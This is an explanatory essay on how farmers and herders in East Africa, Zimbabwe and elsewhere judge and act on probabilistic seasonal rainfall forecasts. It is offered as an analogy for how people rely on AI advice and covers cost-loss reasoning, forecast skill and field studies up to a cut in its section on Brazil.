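# How lay users calibrate reliance on probabilistic AI advice in high-stakes livelihoods

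## What a probabilistic forecast says and what it means to rely on it well

Reliance is the degree to which advice changes what a person does. It is hard to know how much to rely on an adviser that is useful but sometimes wrong, and mistakes are expensive for people whose income for a year depends on one decision, such as when to plant or whether to sell animals before a drought. Farmers have faced this problem for decades with seasonal forecasts, which predict features of a coming season, such as total rainfall or the start of the rains, weeks or months ahead. Since 2025, many have also faced it with artificial intelligence. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts of the local start of the monsoon, made partly with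 AI weather models.

A deterministic forecast gives a single outcome, such as the rains starting in the second week of June, and does not state the chance that it is wrong. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each outcome, such as a 60% chance that the rains start that week and a 40% chance that they start later. The probabilistic forecast provides more information and shows its uncertainty, but it is harder to use because a farmer has to work out what a 60% chance means for when to sow.

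Evidence about people who use forecasts is useful for understanding people who use AI advice because both face much the same problem. The advice comes from a model that the user cannot inspect and that is sometimes wrong, and the most an adviser can offer is an honest statement of how likely the advice is to be right. The user bears the loss, and also knows things about the soil, the household and its debts that the adviser does not. Researchers have a long record of how people with their own livelihoods at stake act on forecasts or ignore them, and what happens to them that season. The comparison has limits, since a weather service answers a narrow question that can be checked by the end of the season, while a chatbot answers almost anything.

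### How a seasonal forecast is made and worded

Seasonal forecasts can estimate the odds of a wet or dry season three months ahead, although nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that far in advance. They are possible because some parts of the climate system, above all sea surface temperature, change slowly and affect those odds on land. The best-known example is El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that makes drought more likely in some regions and floods more likely in others.

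*Lessons from integrated seasonal forecast-crop modelling in Africa* (Mkuhlani, Zinyengere and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of turning sea temperatures into a rainfall forecast. Statistical methods use past records, either to fit an equation that links sea temperature to later rainfall or to find past years that resemble the present one. Dynamical methods run a computer simulation of ocean, land and atmosphere. The simulations do fairly well over areas hundreds of kilometres across and poorly at ten kilometres, which is still far larger than a farm. In much of Africa, experts from the national weather services then meet at a regional climate outlook forum, compare the results with each other and with local experience, and agree on a single forecast. Forecasts made far in advance have low accuracy except in years with a marked El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña.

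Seasonal rainfall forecasts usually give probabilities for three categories. Forecasters rank a place's past seasons by total rainfall and split them into thirds, called terciles. The driest third is "below normal", the middle third "normal" and the wettest third "above normal". Based on the historical record alone, each category has a 33% chance. A forecast adjusts those odds, often modestly. For the long rains of 2001, the Drought Monitoring Centre in Nairobi gave northern Kenya a 25% chance of above-normal rain, 40% of normal and 35% of below-normal. For southern Ethiopia, it gave 35%, 40% and 25%, respectively.

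Forecasts often reach the public without their probabilities. In August 2026 the Southern African Development Community, a bloc of governments, announced its outlook for the coming rains. The release, carried in allAfrica's *SADC Outlook Favours Drier Conditions Across Much of Southern Africa* (2026), states that below-normal rainfall "is favoured" across Zimbabwe, Botswana, most of South Africa and several of their neighbours. It gives no percentages, so a reader could take "favoured" to mean 40% or 80%. The same Pacific warming, El Niño, is linked to the opposite outlook further north. Xinhua's *East Africa forecasts above-average rainfall amid El Nino* (2026) reports a wetter-than-normal outlook for October to December, with 1997 and 2023 as the most similar past years. Officials there asked people to plan by the forecast and to treat the two earlier years only as context.

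People can also easily mistake a confident forecast about the ocean for a confident forecast about rain. The *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026), from the United Nations' weather agency, WMO, reports a strengthening El Niño on which the models agree closely. The US Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83% chance that this El Niño would be stronger in October to December than any since 1950. It added that the usual effects on land were more likely, "though not guaranteed". Suppose an El Niño that strong raises the chance of a dry season in some district from 33% to 50%. The chance of a dry season there is then 0.83 × 50% plus 0.17 × 33%, or about 47%, so a farmer who takes 83% to be the chance of a dry season nearly doubles the correct figure.

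Suppose a seasonal forecast gives a 45% chance of below-normal rainfall, 35% normal and 20% above normal. If a weather service issued this forecast in a hundred seasons and the probabilities were exactly right, about 45 seasons would be dry, 35 normal and 20 wet. Many listeners would reduce the forecast to "it will be dry", but about 55 of those seasons would not be dry, even though the forecast was not at fault. A farmer also could not easily learn from experience that the forecast was worth having. Distinguishing a true 45% from the 33% in the historical record, with the usual margin of two standard errors, takes about seventy seasons with that same forecast. Farmers don't see that many in a working life, so they have to judge the forecaster on far less evidence than they need.

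### Calibration, skill and the Brier score

A probabilistic forecast is worth using when it is both calibrated and skillful. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a service that gave each of three categories a 33% chance every year would be perfectly calibrated over the long run without helping farmers tell one year from another. Skill measures how much better a forecast does than a stated baseline, such as the historical average.

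The Brier score is a common measure of forecast skill. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome is recorded as 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over many forecasts, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The table shows the calculation for four invented seasons, with below-normal rain as the event.

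| Season | Forecast chance of below-normal rain | Below-normal rain? | Squared error of the forecast | Squared error of a constant 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Yes | 0.303 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 45% | No | 0.203 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 20% | No | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 60% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.444 |
| Average | | | 0.176 | 0.278 |

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the two averages, here 1 − 0.176/0.278, or about 37%. A deterministic forecaster who predicted that every season except season 3 would be dry would have been right in three of the four seasons, missing only season 2. That forecaster's Brier score would still be 0.25, because the score treats a flat prediction as a probability of 100%, so the one miss counts in full.

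Real forecasts are usually much less skillful than the one in this example. A perfectly calibrated 45% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.248, only 5% better than the 0.261 that a constant 33% forecast would score in the same seasons. Aitken and colleagues report gains of 5–10% over the historical average for their Indian forecasts, pooled over lead times of up to four weeks. Such a forecast can be well worth having and still look unimpressive to someone who follows it for a few years.

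The choice of baseline matters as much as the score. For a question about reliance, the relevant baseline is what the person would have believed without the advice. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a region in India where the monsoon has not arrived by 26 June. Based on the historical record alone, the chance that it arrives in the following week is 9%, because in most years it has already come. But a farmer there can see that it has not come, and including that fact raises the chance to 42%. A forecast of 25% would look informative compared with the 9%, but it would be worse than what the farmer could have worked out without it.

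### When a probability should change a decision

Whether a 40% chance of drought is high enough to act on depends on what a farmer can do about it and what that would cost. The cost-loss rule is the simplest way to decide. Let C be the cost of a protective step, such as buying drought-tolerant seed, L the loss it would avoid in a drought, and p the probability of drought. Taking the step costs C whether or not the drought comes, while not taking it costs p × L on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

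Two farmers receive the same forecast of a 40% chance of drought, and each would lose 500 dollars in a drought. Amina can protect her crop for 100 dollars, so her ratio of cost to loss is 0.2. Her expected loss without protection is 200 dollars, so she should pay the 100. Joseph's land is harder to protect and would cost him 300 dollars, a ratio of 0.6. His expected loss is also 200 dollars, so he should keep his money. Over ten such seasons with four droughts, protecting every time would cost Amina 1,000 dollars and Joseph 3,000, and each would avoid 2,000 dollars in losses.

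In six of the ten seasons, no drought comes and Amina gets nothing for her 100 dollars. In the other four, drought comes and Joseph loses his crop. Both decided correctly every time, but a neighbour who judged them by the harvest would fault one of them each year.

A deterministic message would have served one of them badly. "Expect drought" would have pushed Joseph into a bad purchase, and "no drought expected" would have talked Amina out of a good one. Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that farmers do better with calibrated probabilities than with a single statement derived from them, because each farmer knows circumstances that the forecaster cannot see. In their example, there is a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start. A household that would go hungry if the crop failed may be right to wait, while one with a salary may be right to plant. The result assumes that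 farmers understand the probabilities, and Aitken and colleagues note that comprehension varies with phrasing.

The rule as stated values every dollar equally, which poor households cannot do. If losing $500 means selling the plough, the real loss is more than $500, so the true ratio of cost to loss is lower and protection makes sense at a smaller probability. Aitken and colleagues conclude that a cautious farmer may respond to an accurate forecast by buying hardy seed that yields less on average, which lowers expected profit but leaves the household better off. Harvest or income figures from a single season therefore cannot show whether the advice helped. The researchers propose checking whether farmers change their decisions, reasoning that people who understand a forecast would act on it only if it was useful to them. This measure depends on farmers understanding the forecast, since one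 who mistakes a 40% chance for a certainty can also change a decision.

The rule also shows that a modest forecast should seldom change what a farmer does. Without a forecast, Amina and Joseph would have gone by the historical 33%, and Amina would have protected and Joseph would not, as they do at 40%. The 40% forecast changes the best choice only for farmers with ratios between 0.33 and 0.40. For a farmer with a ratio of 0.4, who can avoid a 500-dollar loss by spending 200 dollars, a forecast of 45% makes protecting the better choice, with an average gain of 25 dollars a season. A much stronger forecast, or one that pointed to a wet year and let Amina save her 100 dollars, would matter to more people. But if a survey found that most farmers did the same thing after a 40% forecast as before it, that would not show that they had ignored the forecast.

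### Trust, belief and reliance

Few people replace their own expectations with a forecast outright. They have a prior belief, formed from past seasons, neighbours and local signs, and they move it some way towards what they hear. Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian Herders*, write this as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × prior belief + w × forecast

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and stands for trust, a person's belief about how accurate the source is. At w = 0 the listener ignores the forecast, and at w = 1 the listener adopts it completely. With a prior belief of 10% and a forecast of 40%, a listener with w = 0.5 ends up at 25%. The formula simplifies the full rule for revising probabilities, and people may not follow it, but it separates trust in a source from how much a forecast changes someone's belief, which the word "trust" tends to conflate. Two people can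 trust a source equally and still change their beliefs by different amounts, because a forecast that matches what someone already believed doesn't change that person's belief.

The right value of w depends on how accurate the source is compared with what the listener already knows. Full trust is safe only if the forecast contains everything the listener knew beforehand. Some people will take the number at face value, and they gain only if it is better than the belief it replaces, so Aitken and colleagues insist on building farmers' own information into the forecast. A visible mistake can also lower w, as happened among coffee growers in Karnataka.

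Reliance differs from trust because it concerns the decision, and the cost-loss ratio determines whether a given level of trust changes that decision. Underreliance means giving advice less weight in a decision than its accuracy and the person's stakes justify. Misplaced trust does harm only when it moves a belief across the threshold at which the best action changes. Suppose that Amina's prior belief in a drought is 10%, the forecast is 40%, and the forecaster's record justifies a weight of 0.5. Her belief should then be 25%, above her threshold of 20%, and she should protect. If she gives the forecast a weight of only 0.25, her belief is 17.5% and she does nothing, which costs her 25 dollars on average. If she gives it a weight of 0.9, her belief is 37%, well above what the record justifies, but she makes the same correct decision as at 0.5.

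Overreliance is the opposite error, giving advice more weight than its accuracy and the stakes justify. It can arise in two ways. First, a user can give the source too much weight. If Joseph believes the chance of drought is 30% and hears 70% from a source that deserves a weight of 0.5, his belief should rise to 50%, which is below his 60% threshold for buying protection. If he adopts the 70% figure instead, he pays for protection. Second, a user can misunderstand the forecast, however much he trusts the source. Joseph hears "40%, the most likely outcome", remembers it as "drought", and acts as if the chance were 100%. A better reputation for the forecaster would make this second error worse, and only a change in how people interpret the number would correct it.

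### East African herders: trust without reliance

The clearest case of people believing a forecast but not acting on it comes from the dry rangelands of southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya. *Assessing the value of climate forecast information for pastoralists* (Luseno, McPeak and colleagues, 2002; published as a journal article in 2003) reports a survey of herding households at ten sites, conducted just before the long rains of 2001 and again after them. The area had just come through a severe drought, so interest in rain was presumably as high as it ever gets.

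The researchers first tested whether herders could think in probabilities. They gave each household head twelve stones to divide into three piles, for above-normal, normal and below-normal rain, with more stones for outcomes the person thought more likely. Most respondents had not finished primary school, and many in Ethiopia had never attended. Only about 10% put all twelve stones in one pile, and almost half did not put a majority in any pile. This is good evidence that uncertainty about rain was a familiar idea, but weaker evidence that people would understand a percentage read out on the radio, which is a different task.

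Roughly a fifth of the sample had heard a forecast from a modern source, nearly always by radio. Among those who had heard one about the amount of rain in their own area, 71% had at least some confidence in it, but fewer than 10% changed anything they did. There was a similar gap for traditional forecasters, who read the stars, the clouds and the intestines of slaughtered animals. Although 93% had at least some confidence in their rainfall forecasts, only 15% changed their behaviour in response.

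Luseno and colleagues attribute these figures, which look like serious underuse of forecasts, to the way herders work. Herders usually send scouts ahead to check for grass, water and a safe route before they move their animals, rather than moving because rain is likely somewhere. Forecasts do not affect sales much either, because a dry season cuts milk income, which is a reason to sell animals, but also shrinks the herd, which is a reason to keep the rest. Under the cost-loss rule, a herder who can wait, look and then move loses little by not acting early, so the ratio of cost to avoidable loss is high. If the cost exceeds the avoidable loss, the ratio is above 1 and no probability can justify acting early, so the herder is right to ignore the forecast, however accurate it is and however much the herder trusts it.

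The exceptions fit this explanation. Most of the people who acted on a forecast changed something about crops, such as whether to plant, when to sow or which seed to use, and crops can't be moved to where the rain falls. People at Ngambo, the Kenyan site where farming mattered most, had fields to prepare before the rains and wanted a rainfall forecast almost ten weeks ahead, about twice the average for the whole sample. The official forecast came out less than a month before the season. It gave rainfall totals, but 71% of respondents ranked the starting date as the most useful thing to know. So some of the inaction reflects a forecast that came late and gave less useful information.

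Whether the herders changed their beliefs is much less certain. Luseno and colleagues compared the piles of stones with the official forecast and found that people who had heard and preferred modern forecasts were no closer to it than anyone else. Lybbert and colleagues reanalysed the same survey with more elaborate statistics and found strong updating, mainly towards good news. The published version, *Bayesian herders* (2007), reports the reverse: recipients revised their expectations of below-normal rain but not of above-normal rain. The survey can hardly settle the question. Only 30 of the 244 households in the 2004 analysis had both heard the forecast and believed it, and the survey recorded beliefs only once, after the forecast had gone out, so the analysts had to estimate what those 30 had thought before. Some of their estimates put w between about 1.3 and 1.8, which would mean that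 herders adjusted their beliefs past the forecast. It seems fair to conclude that some herders took the forecast in, but the direction in which it moved their beliefs remains open. The finding about behaviour does not depend on the modelling because it rests on direct answers.

It is also specific to its time and place. Even in 2001, some herders waited too long and lost cattle that had grown too weak to reach better pasture, and Luseno and colleagues list towns, parks, new farmland and violence among the things that cut herders off from the land they fall back on. Where waiting becomes more dangerous, acting early saves more, and a forecast that once had no bearing on herders' decisions becomes relevant to them. Mercy Corps' *Climate Information that Moves with Pastoralists* (2025), which summarises a review of 51 studies, finds that forecasts can shape herd movements and drought preparations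 when they are local, timely and delivered by people herders trust. Most services don't meet these conditions, and restricted movement and lack of money still keep many herders from acting.

Herders who lack the money to act on a forecast show no response to it in a survey, just like those who use a scout, but the consequences for them are worse. *Improved climate forecasts alone won't protect Africa's poorest farmers* (2026) describes a simulation of herding communities in seven southern African countries, in which better forecasts on their own brought only modest benefits. Wealthier owners could sell animals before a drought and rebuild the herd afterwards. Poorer owners lacked the money to do this and kept their animals on failing pasture, whatever the forecast. These results depend on the model's assumptions about wealth and grazing and are not observations of real herders. In the simulation,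 forecasts became substantially more useful once households also had support, such as supplementary feed or drought insurance, that let them act on the warning.

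## Zimbabwe: a drought forecast that seemed to fail, and the workshops that followed

Herders in Ethiopia and Kenya who trusted a forecast mostly carried on as before, but a few years earlier many farmers in Zimbabwe had planted only a small part of their fields after hearing in late 1997 that drought was coming. Rain then fell in near-average amounts over more than half of the country, and the weather service was blamed. The episode prompted a group of researchers to find out whether farmers could use the same kind of forecast well if someone explained it to them.

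### How an even chance became a drought

By mid-1997 a strong El Niño was developing, and earlier ones had brought drought to much of southern Africa. In September, weather services from eleven countries met climate scientists in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, for the region's first climate outlook forum. NOAA (1997), the US ocean and weather agency, published the forum's statement. The forecasters expected roughly normal rain over most of the region in October and November, then a shift towards dry conditions from December, with a stronger shift further south. They could not say how far north the serious shortfalls would reach, and they strongly advised users to ask their national weather service what the outlook meant.

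The forecast for Zimbabwe's main rains, from January to March 1998, gave a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal and 15% of above-normal. Anthony Patt, who later led the research with farmers, reports these figures in an article for the publisher Tudor Rose. The chance of a dry season had risen from the historical 33% to 50%, a large change for a seasonal forecast, but the season was still equally likely not to be dry.

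The forecast's probabilities did not reach the farmers. Newspapers and broadcasters reported the "mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Patt found that Zimbabwe's extension agents, who advise farmers, put forecasts into deterministic terms to avoid confusing people. Many farmers concluded that there would be no rain at all. Research on risk communication suggested that advisers stay credible over time only if they discuss the full forecast.

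The size of this mistake depends on what planting costs. Suppose a field costs 100 dollars to plant and the crop fails completely in a below-normal season. At the historical 33% chance of such a season, planting pays on average if a good harvest is worth more than about 150 dollars. At 50%, the harvest must be worth more than 200 dollars. The forecast was therefore a reason to leave empty the poorest fields, worth between 150 and 200 dollars in a good year, and to plant the others. Someone who took drought as certain would plant nothing. "Below normal" also includes seasons that are only a little dry, in which much of the crop survives, so the real thresholds were lower. A household that could not afford to lose the 100 dollars had more reason not to plant, but no reason to treat a 50% chance as a certainty.

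Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their land. Patt adds that some of them had no choice, because they could not get credit. A lender loses its loan in a drought and earns only the interest in a good year, so it will stop lending even when the chance of drought is low enough that the farmer would still do well to plant. Where a bank refused credit because of the forecast, the unplanted land is therefore not evidence that the farmer relied on the forecast.

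### Rain, harvest and blame

Heavy rain in late January brought the season's total close to average over more than half of Zimbabwe, according to FEWS's *Slowdown of Rainfall and High Temperatures Increase Risk of Crop Stress* (1998), a bulletin from a US-funded famine warning service. But most of the southeast had received 60% or less of its average by the end of that month, and much of Matabeleland South stayed dry throughout. The drought warning was about right for farmers there, though it seemed to fail for the country as a whole and for farmers further north.

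It is harder to say how much the warning reduced food production. FAO/WFP (1998), a joint report by the United Nations' two food agencies, estimated that planting in Zimbabwe fell by 25–30% from the year before, and attributed the drop to both the late rains and the repeated drought warnings. FAO's *ZIMBABWE (17 November)* estimated the 1997 maize harvest at 2.2 million tonnes. The 1998 harvest was 1.47 million tonnes, which FAO's *ZIMBABWE (2 June)* describes as below average but much better than anticipated.

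The harvest fell by a third. If maize planting fell in line with planting as a whole, output per planted hectare dropped by only about 5–11%, and most of the shortfall came from farmers planting less land. The warnings may have caused less of the loss than this suggests, because some of the unplanted land lay in the dry south and would have yielded little, and some farmers were waiting for rain. FAO's *Foodcrops & Shortages 11/98* (1998) attributes the whole fall to erratic rainfall and does not mention the warnings. The figures cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the rainfall, but they make it hard to believe that the warnings had no effect.

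Farmers elsewhere in the region also responded. Smallholders in South Africa's North-West province cut their planted area after an intensive El Niño awareness campaign. Mkuhlani and colleagues cite this as a case of forecasts benefiting farmers, but it shows only that the campaign changed what farmers did. Since the UN agencies found normal to above-normal rain across most of the region, some of those farmers probably gave up a harvest they could have had. In Malawi, where the September forum had called the outlook uncertain, farmers planted more cassava and sweet potatoes, probably because of the drought warnings, according to FEWS. The government still expected 27% more maize than the year before. If the drought does not come, farmers lose much less by having added a hardy crop than by having abandoned one that needs more water, so adding one can be sensible even when the odds of drought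 rise only modestly.

In Zimbabwe, people accused the weather service of having misled them into a smaller harvest. The accusation was unfair by the standards of a probabilistic forecast, since the forecast had given near-normal rain a 35% chance. But that defence offers little reassurance to a farmer who has just lost half a harvest. Roger Blench, in a briefing for the British research institute ODI (1999), also points out a problem with it: when a forecast gives some chance to all three categories, no single season can prove it wrong.

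The next season, forecasters predicted above-average rain over southern Africa for January to March 1999, but less than average fell. Blench calls the forecasts for both seasons technical failures. But if each forecast gave its favoured category a 50% chance, two misses in a row would happen one time in four even if those probabilities were correct. Farmers who had heard "drought" one year and "good rains" the next could only conclude that the forecasters had been wrong twice.

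It is uncertain how far trust fell. Patt and Blench both describe criticism and scepticism, but neither gives a survey of trust from before and after the forecast. IEMA's *El Niño forecasts help farmers* (2005) reports that Patt's team still met a fair degree of scepticism when it began work in the villages in September 2000. Some of that scepticism may have predated the 1997 forecast.

### Six constraints on using a forecast

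In 2002 Patt and Chiedza Gwata, of the University of Zimbabwe, named six things that stop farmers from using forecasts. Most of these had already applied in 1997, and Patt explains each one in a Tudor Rose article.

Credibility is the obvious problem, because a farmer who remembers a bad forecast may ignore the next several. Legitimacy depends on whose interests the forecast serves. Farmers had seen bankers use it to refuse them loans, and it threatened to displace the village's own ways of predicting rain, so a farmer could think the forecast accurate and still reject it. Scale is a problem because a national forecast tells a farmer little about one village, as the contrast between north and south showed that season. Understanding was a problem when people took a 50% chance of below-normal rain to mean that there would certainly be no rain.

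The last two constraints, late delivery and a lack of choices, have little to do with what farmers think. Established procedures sent the forecast through national, provincial and local meetings, which could take weeks, so it often reached farmers after they had bought seed and started to plant. For some farmers, the local shop might not stock the variety that suited the forecast, or the family might have no oxen to plough with at the right time.

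Patt argued that better communication could ease at least four of the six problems. The weather service could send the forecast out within days, explain that it gives probabilities, and work out responses with each village, using the village's own rainfall signs as well as the forecast. These steps would not supply seed to shops or oxen to families that lack them.

### Betting on rain

The extension agents acted as if farmers could not handle probabilities. Patt, Gwata and Pablo Suarez of Boston University tested this by having almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities bet on a modified roulette wheel. Tudor Rose published Patt's description of two of the games.

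In the first, half of the wheel was red and half green. A winning bet paid 2 Zimbabwe dollars on red and 3 on green. The average payout was therefore 1.00 on red and 1.50 on green, and the chance of winning nothing was the same, so even a very cautious player had no reason to bet on red. But almost everyone bet on red at least once in the first five rounds.

The second game was closer to farming. The researchers marked the wheel with "good rains" and "drought" and changed the sizes of the two areas over ten rounds. Planting maize paid 5 dollars in good rains and nothing in drought. Planting millet paid 3 dollars in good rains and 2 in drought. If g is the chance of good rains, maize pays 5g on average and millet pays 3g + 2(1 − g), or 2 + g, so maize pays more on average when g is above 50%. The 1997 forecast gave an even chance of drought. At those odds, both crops would pay 2.50 dollars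 on average, and a cautious player would choose millet because it never pays less than 2 dollars.

Farmers changed their bets as the odds changed. They then returned to the red and green wheel for five more rounds, and this time almost half bet on green every time. Someone choosing colours at random would do that about 3% of the time. Close to 60% of the women found the best strategy, compared with slightly more than 30% of the men. Patt does not explain the difference, but if the group was split about evenly between women and men, it is too large to be due to chance.

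These results are strong evidence against the claim that poor farmers cannot use probabilities, and they fit the earlier finding that East African herders had little trouble dividing piles of stones. They are weaker evidence that farmers learned to read odds. In the first game, the two colours were equally likely throughout, so a player could win by noticing that green paid more, without thinking about chances. The maize and millet game is a better test because only the odds changed, but Patt reports only that bets moved with the odds, not how many players switched crops near the 50% mark. More than half of the farmers were still placing some bets on red at the end.

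The wheel was easier to deal with than a real season because players could see the odds as areas and got twenty results in one sitting. A farmer hears the odds as words on the radio and gets one result a year. Still, the games show that a short period of practice with visible odds can change how people bet, and that the 1997 confusion came at least partly from how the forecast reached people.

### The workshops in four villages

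From 2000 to 2004 the researchers ran yearly workshops in four villages, Tiya, Mhakwe, Mafa and Mkoka, chosen to represent different growing conditions. *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) reports the results, and Patt's article for Tudor Rose describes the method in detail.

To avoid the delay, the organisers held each workshop within days of the regional forum, and they invited about 50 farmers. The farmers spoke first, recalling the previous season's forecast, how the rain had fallen and which varieties had done best. They then presented their own local signs for the season ahead. Next, the researchers presented the new forecast with its probabilities, as the national weather service had adapted it for Zimbabwe. They answered questions about El Niño, compared the forecast with the local signs, and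 used the village's past rainfall to work out how much rain "below normal" might mean. Extension agents then discussed which varieties to plant and when, and the day ended with a meal.

Starting with last year's forecast was a good idea for a service with a damaged reputation. It brought any miss into the open, with people there to explain what the probabilities had been, before anyone asked farmers to believe the next forecast. Farmers said they had more confidence in the forecast after asking questions about it, and thought better of the radio forecast once they realised it was the same one.

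After the harvests of 2003 and 2004, interviewers surveyed a random sample of households in each village, including people who had never been to a workshop, and obtained usable answers from 495. In two villages, the workshop attendees were unusually good farmers, so the researchers did not compare them with the rest. In the other two, where the groups looked alike, most attendees reported using the forecast to make different decisions, compared with roughly 10% of those who had heard it some other way. Patt puts the difference at a factor of five.

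According to a Boston University press release republished by NASA Earth Observatory (2005), two-thirds of the farmers who attended workshops changed their decisions and nobody else did. Patt's figures show a smaller difference, but they are safer to rely on because he explains which villages they come from. The two groups looked alike on what the survey recorded, but farmers chose whether to attend, and those who did may already have been more willing to use the forecast.

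### Did using the forecast raise harvests?

The researchers asked each farmer to estimate yields for that season and earlier ones, and used the answers to score how good the season had been by that farmer's own standards. A farmer with poor soil could therefore still score well in a good year. The researchers then compared the scores of farmers who reported changing decisions because of the forecast with the scores of those who did not.

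| Season | Conditions | Lead of forecast users on the harvest indicator | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | El Niño, below-normal rain | 3.6% | Not significant |
| 2003–04 | No El Niño or La Niña, near-normal rain | 18.7% | Significant at the 90% level |
| Both seasons | | 9.4% | Significant at the 95% level |

The press release attributes these gains to attending a workshop. That claim goes beyond the comparison Tudor Rose reports, which is between users and non-users of the forecast. The figures describe a relative indicator, so a 9.4% lead does not necessarily mean 9.4% more grain.

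Patt and colleagues call this a controlled study and conclude that farmers significantly improved their harvests by using the forecasts. The indicator removes one large source of error by comparing each farmer's harvest with their own past harvests. If forecast users had better land or more skill every year, their past harvests would have been better too, and the comparison would cancel the difference.

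It cannot remove differences that arise in a particular year. A household that managed to buy seed and borrow oxen in 2003 could change its plans in response to the forecast and also harvest more than usual, while a household with a sick adult could do neither. The forecast would then look valuable even if it had contributed nothing. The survey would need to have measured these differences well to rule them out, and farmers would still have chosen for themselves whether to use the forecast.

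Self-reporting may also have exaggerated the benefit of using the forecast. Each farmer reported their decision, harvest and past harvests in a single interview after the season. Farmers with a good crop may have been more inclined to remember making a clever decision, and those who enjoyed the workshops may have wanted to please the organisers. The 495 households in four villages also provided far fewer than 495 independent tests, because neighbours share the same rain.

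The pattern across the two years is also odd, because most of the gain came in the ordinary season, and a drought forecast should help most in a drought. One reasonable explanation is that most farmers' harvests in 2002–03 were close to their smallest ever, so a good decision could make little difference, and that in 2003–04 farmers who did not expect a drought may have planted higher-yielding varieties. But the pattern could also come from differences in farmers' ability, if more capable farmers gain a larger advantage when there is enough rain. Two seasons are too few to tell which explanation is right.

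Besides hearing the probabilities, farmers at the workshops got advice from extension agents and a chance to compare varieties with their neighbours, both of which could raise yields in any year. Neither surveyed season resembled 1997–98, when adequate rain followed a prominent drought warning, so the harvest results cannot show whether workshops would have protected trust through another apparent failure. The evidence that workshops led more people to use the forecast is fairly convincing, because the difference was so large. The harvest gain is plausible and encouraging, but a study that assigns forecasts at random, like a later trial in Telangana, India, is a much better guide to a forecast's effects.

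### Forecasts in Zimbabwe today

Access to forecasts is no longer the main obstacle. Grey (2019), in *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*, surveyed 217 households in Chirumhanzu district and found that 87% received seasonal forecasts or drought predictions, most often by radio. Of those who received forecasts, 54% did not understand them. Among people who got them through the media, 36% thought them inaccurate, 24% accurate and the rest fair. A climate scientist at the weather service told Grey that people in districts with workshops, including Chirumhanzu, now understood seasonal forecasts very well. The survey does not support this, though the workshops may have reached only some of the district's villages.

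Many of the problems Patt and Gwata described also remained. The weather service issued its forecast from August, but extension agents passed it on in October or November, and 44% of the households that received it did so less than a month before the rains. Many of the agents had no training in climate and could not explain the forecast. The service said it would like to work directly with villages but doubted it could sustain the cost. This seriously limits the 2005 result, because a workshop method that works with 50 farmers is of little use to a country that cannot pay to run the workshops.

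Newer figures look much better. For *Access and Use of Seasonal Weather Forecasts for Maize Production in Zimbabwe* (2026), Manzvera, Anaman and colleagues interviewed 502 maize farmers in Manicaland province. For the 2022–23 season, 92% had received a seasonal forecast, and 88% of those reported acting on it. They mostly used it to choose a maize variety (82%) or a planting date (59%). Only 15% changed how much land they planted with maize, the response that had done so much harm in 1997.

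The gap between that 88% and the roughly 10% of farmers outside the workshops who used the forecast twenty years earlier doesn't show that reliance has risen sharply, because the two surveys asked about different things. Patt's team counted people who used the forecast to make different decisions. In the newer survey, a farmer could still count as having used the forecast after consulting it and then planting the usual seed on the usual date, since every maize farmer picks a variety and a planting date each year. The 88% therefore shows that the forecast is now a normal part of planning, but not how often it changes the plan or whether the change is a good one.

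In the same survey, 58% of farmers used indigenous forecasts alongside the official one, reading signs such as the flowering of certain trees or the behaviour of birds. Two-thirds said they would pay for a forecast made for their own farm, about one dollar a month on average, out of a household income of about 75. That suggests a fair amount of trust, or at least hope, although people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually would. Officials and other experts the researchers interviewed still complained that forecasts arrived too late and covered too large an area.

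The strong El Niño of 2026 has presented forecasters with the same problem again. Zimbabwe Now's *El Niño Threat Looms Over 2026/27 Farming Season* reports that the weather service gave an 88–94% chance of an El Niño and, if one develops, a 65% chance of reduced rainfall. The service warned people against making final farming or financial decisions on these early figures, and advised them to prepare as usual while looking for drought-tolerant seed. This advice was far more careful than the message of 1997. But by September the probabilities were missing again. *A drier rainfall season forecasted* (Kamba, 2026), on the ruling party's website, reports the government's seasonal outlook only as "predominantly below-normal" rain for most of the country.

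Forecast probabilities can change meaning before they reach the public. *Zimbabwe braces itself for a 'super' El Niño* (Scoones, 2026) includes a table of past and coming El Niño seasons made with the help of Copilot, an AI assistant. The table lists 1997–98 as a year when Zimbabwe was largely spared. For 2026–27 it gives an 88–94% probability of below-normal rainfall, but that figure appears to be the weather service's probability of an El Niño. The service's own estimate of the chance of below-normal rainfall, with the El Niño already under way, was 65%.

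## Brazil and Australia: forecasts treated as certain

Many farmers in Zimbabwe heard the 1997 forecast as a certainty, but most could still decide how much to plant. In Ceará, a state in Brazil's dry northeast, officials and bankers partly made that decision for farmers by withholding seed and loans until they were satisfied about the rains. Australian farmers made their own decisions in 2023. After months of news about El Niño, many sold livestock early, and prices collapsed. Heavy rain then fell across much of the east.

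### Ceará: seed released by the state

Most of the rain in the Brazilian state of Ceará falls between February and May, and in the 1990s 92% of its farm families had no irrigated land. The state's weather agency, Funceme, began in the 1970s by seeding clouds from aeroplanes, which politicians liked to request for their own districts around election time. A reforming state government re-equipped the agency in the late 1980s, and in the early 1990s it began issuing regular seasonal forecasts. In *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, Lemos, Nelson and colleagues describe how the government used these forecasts, drawing on interviews with officials and a 1998 survey of 484 rural households.

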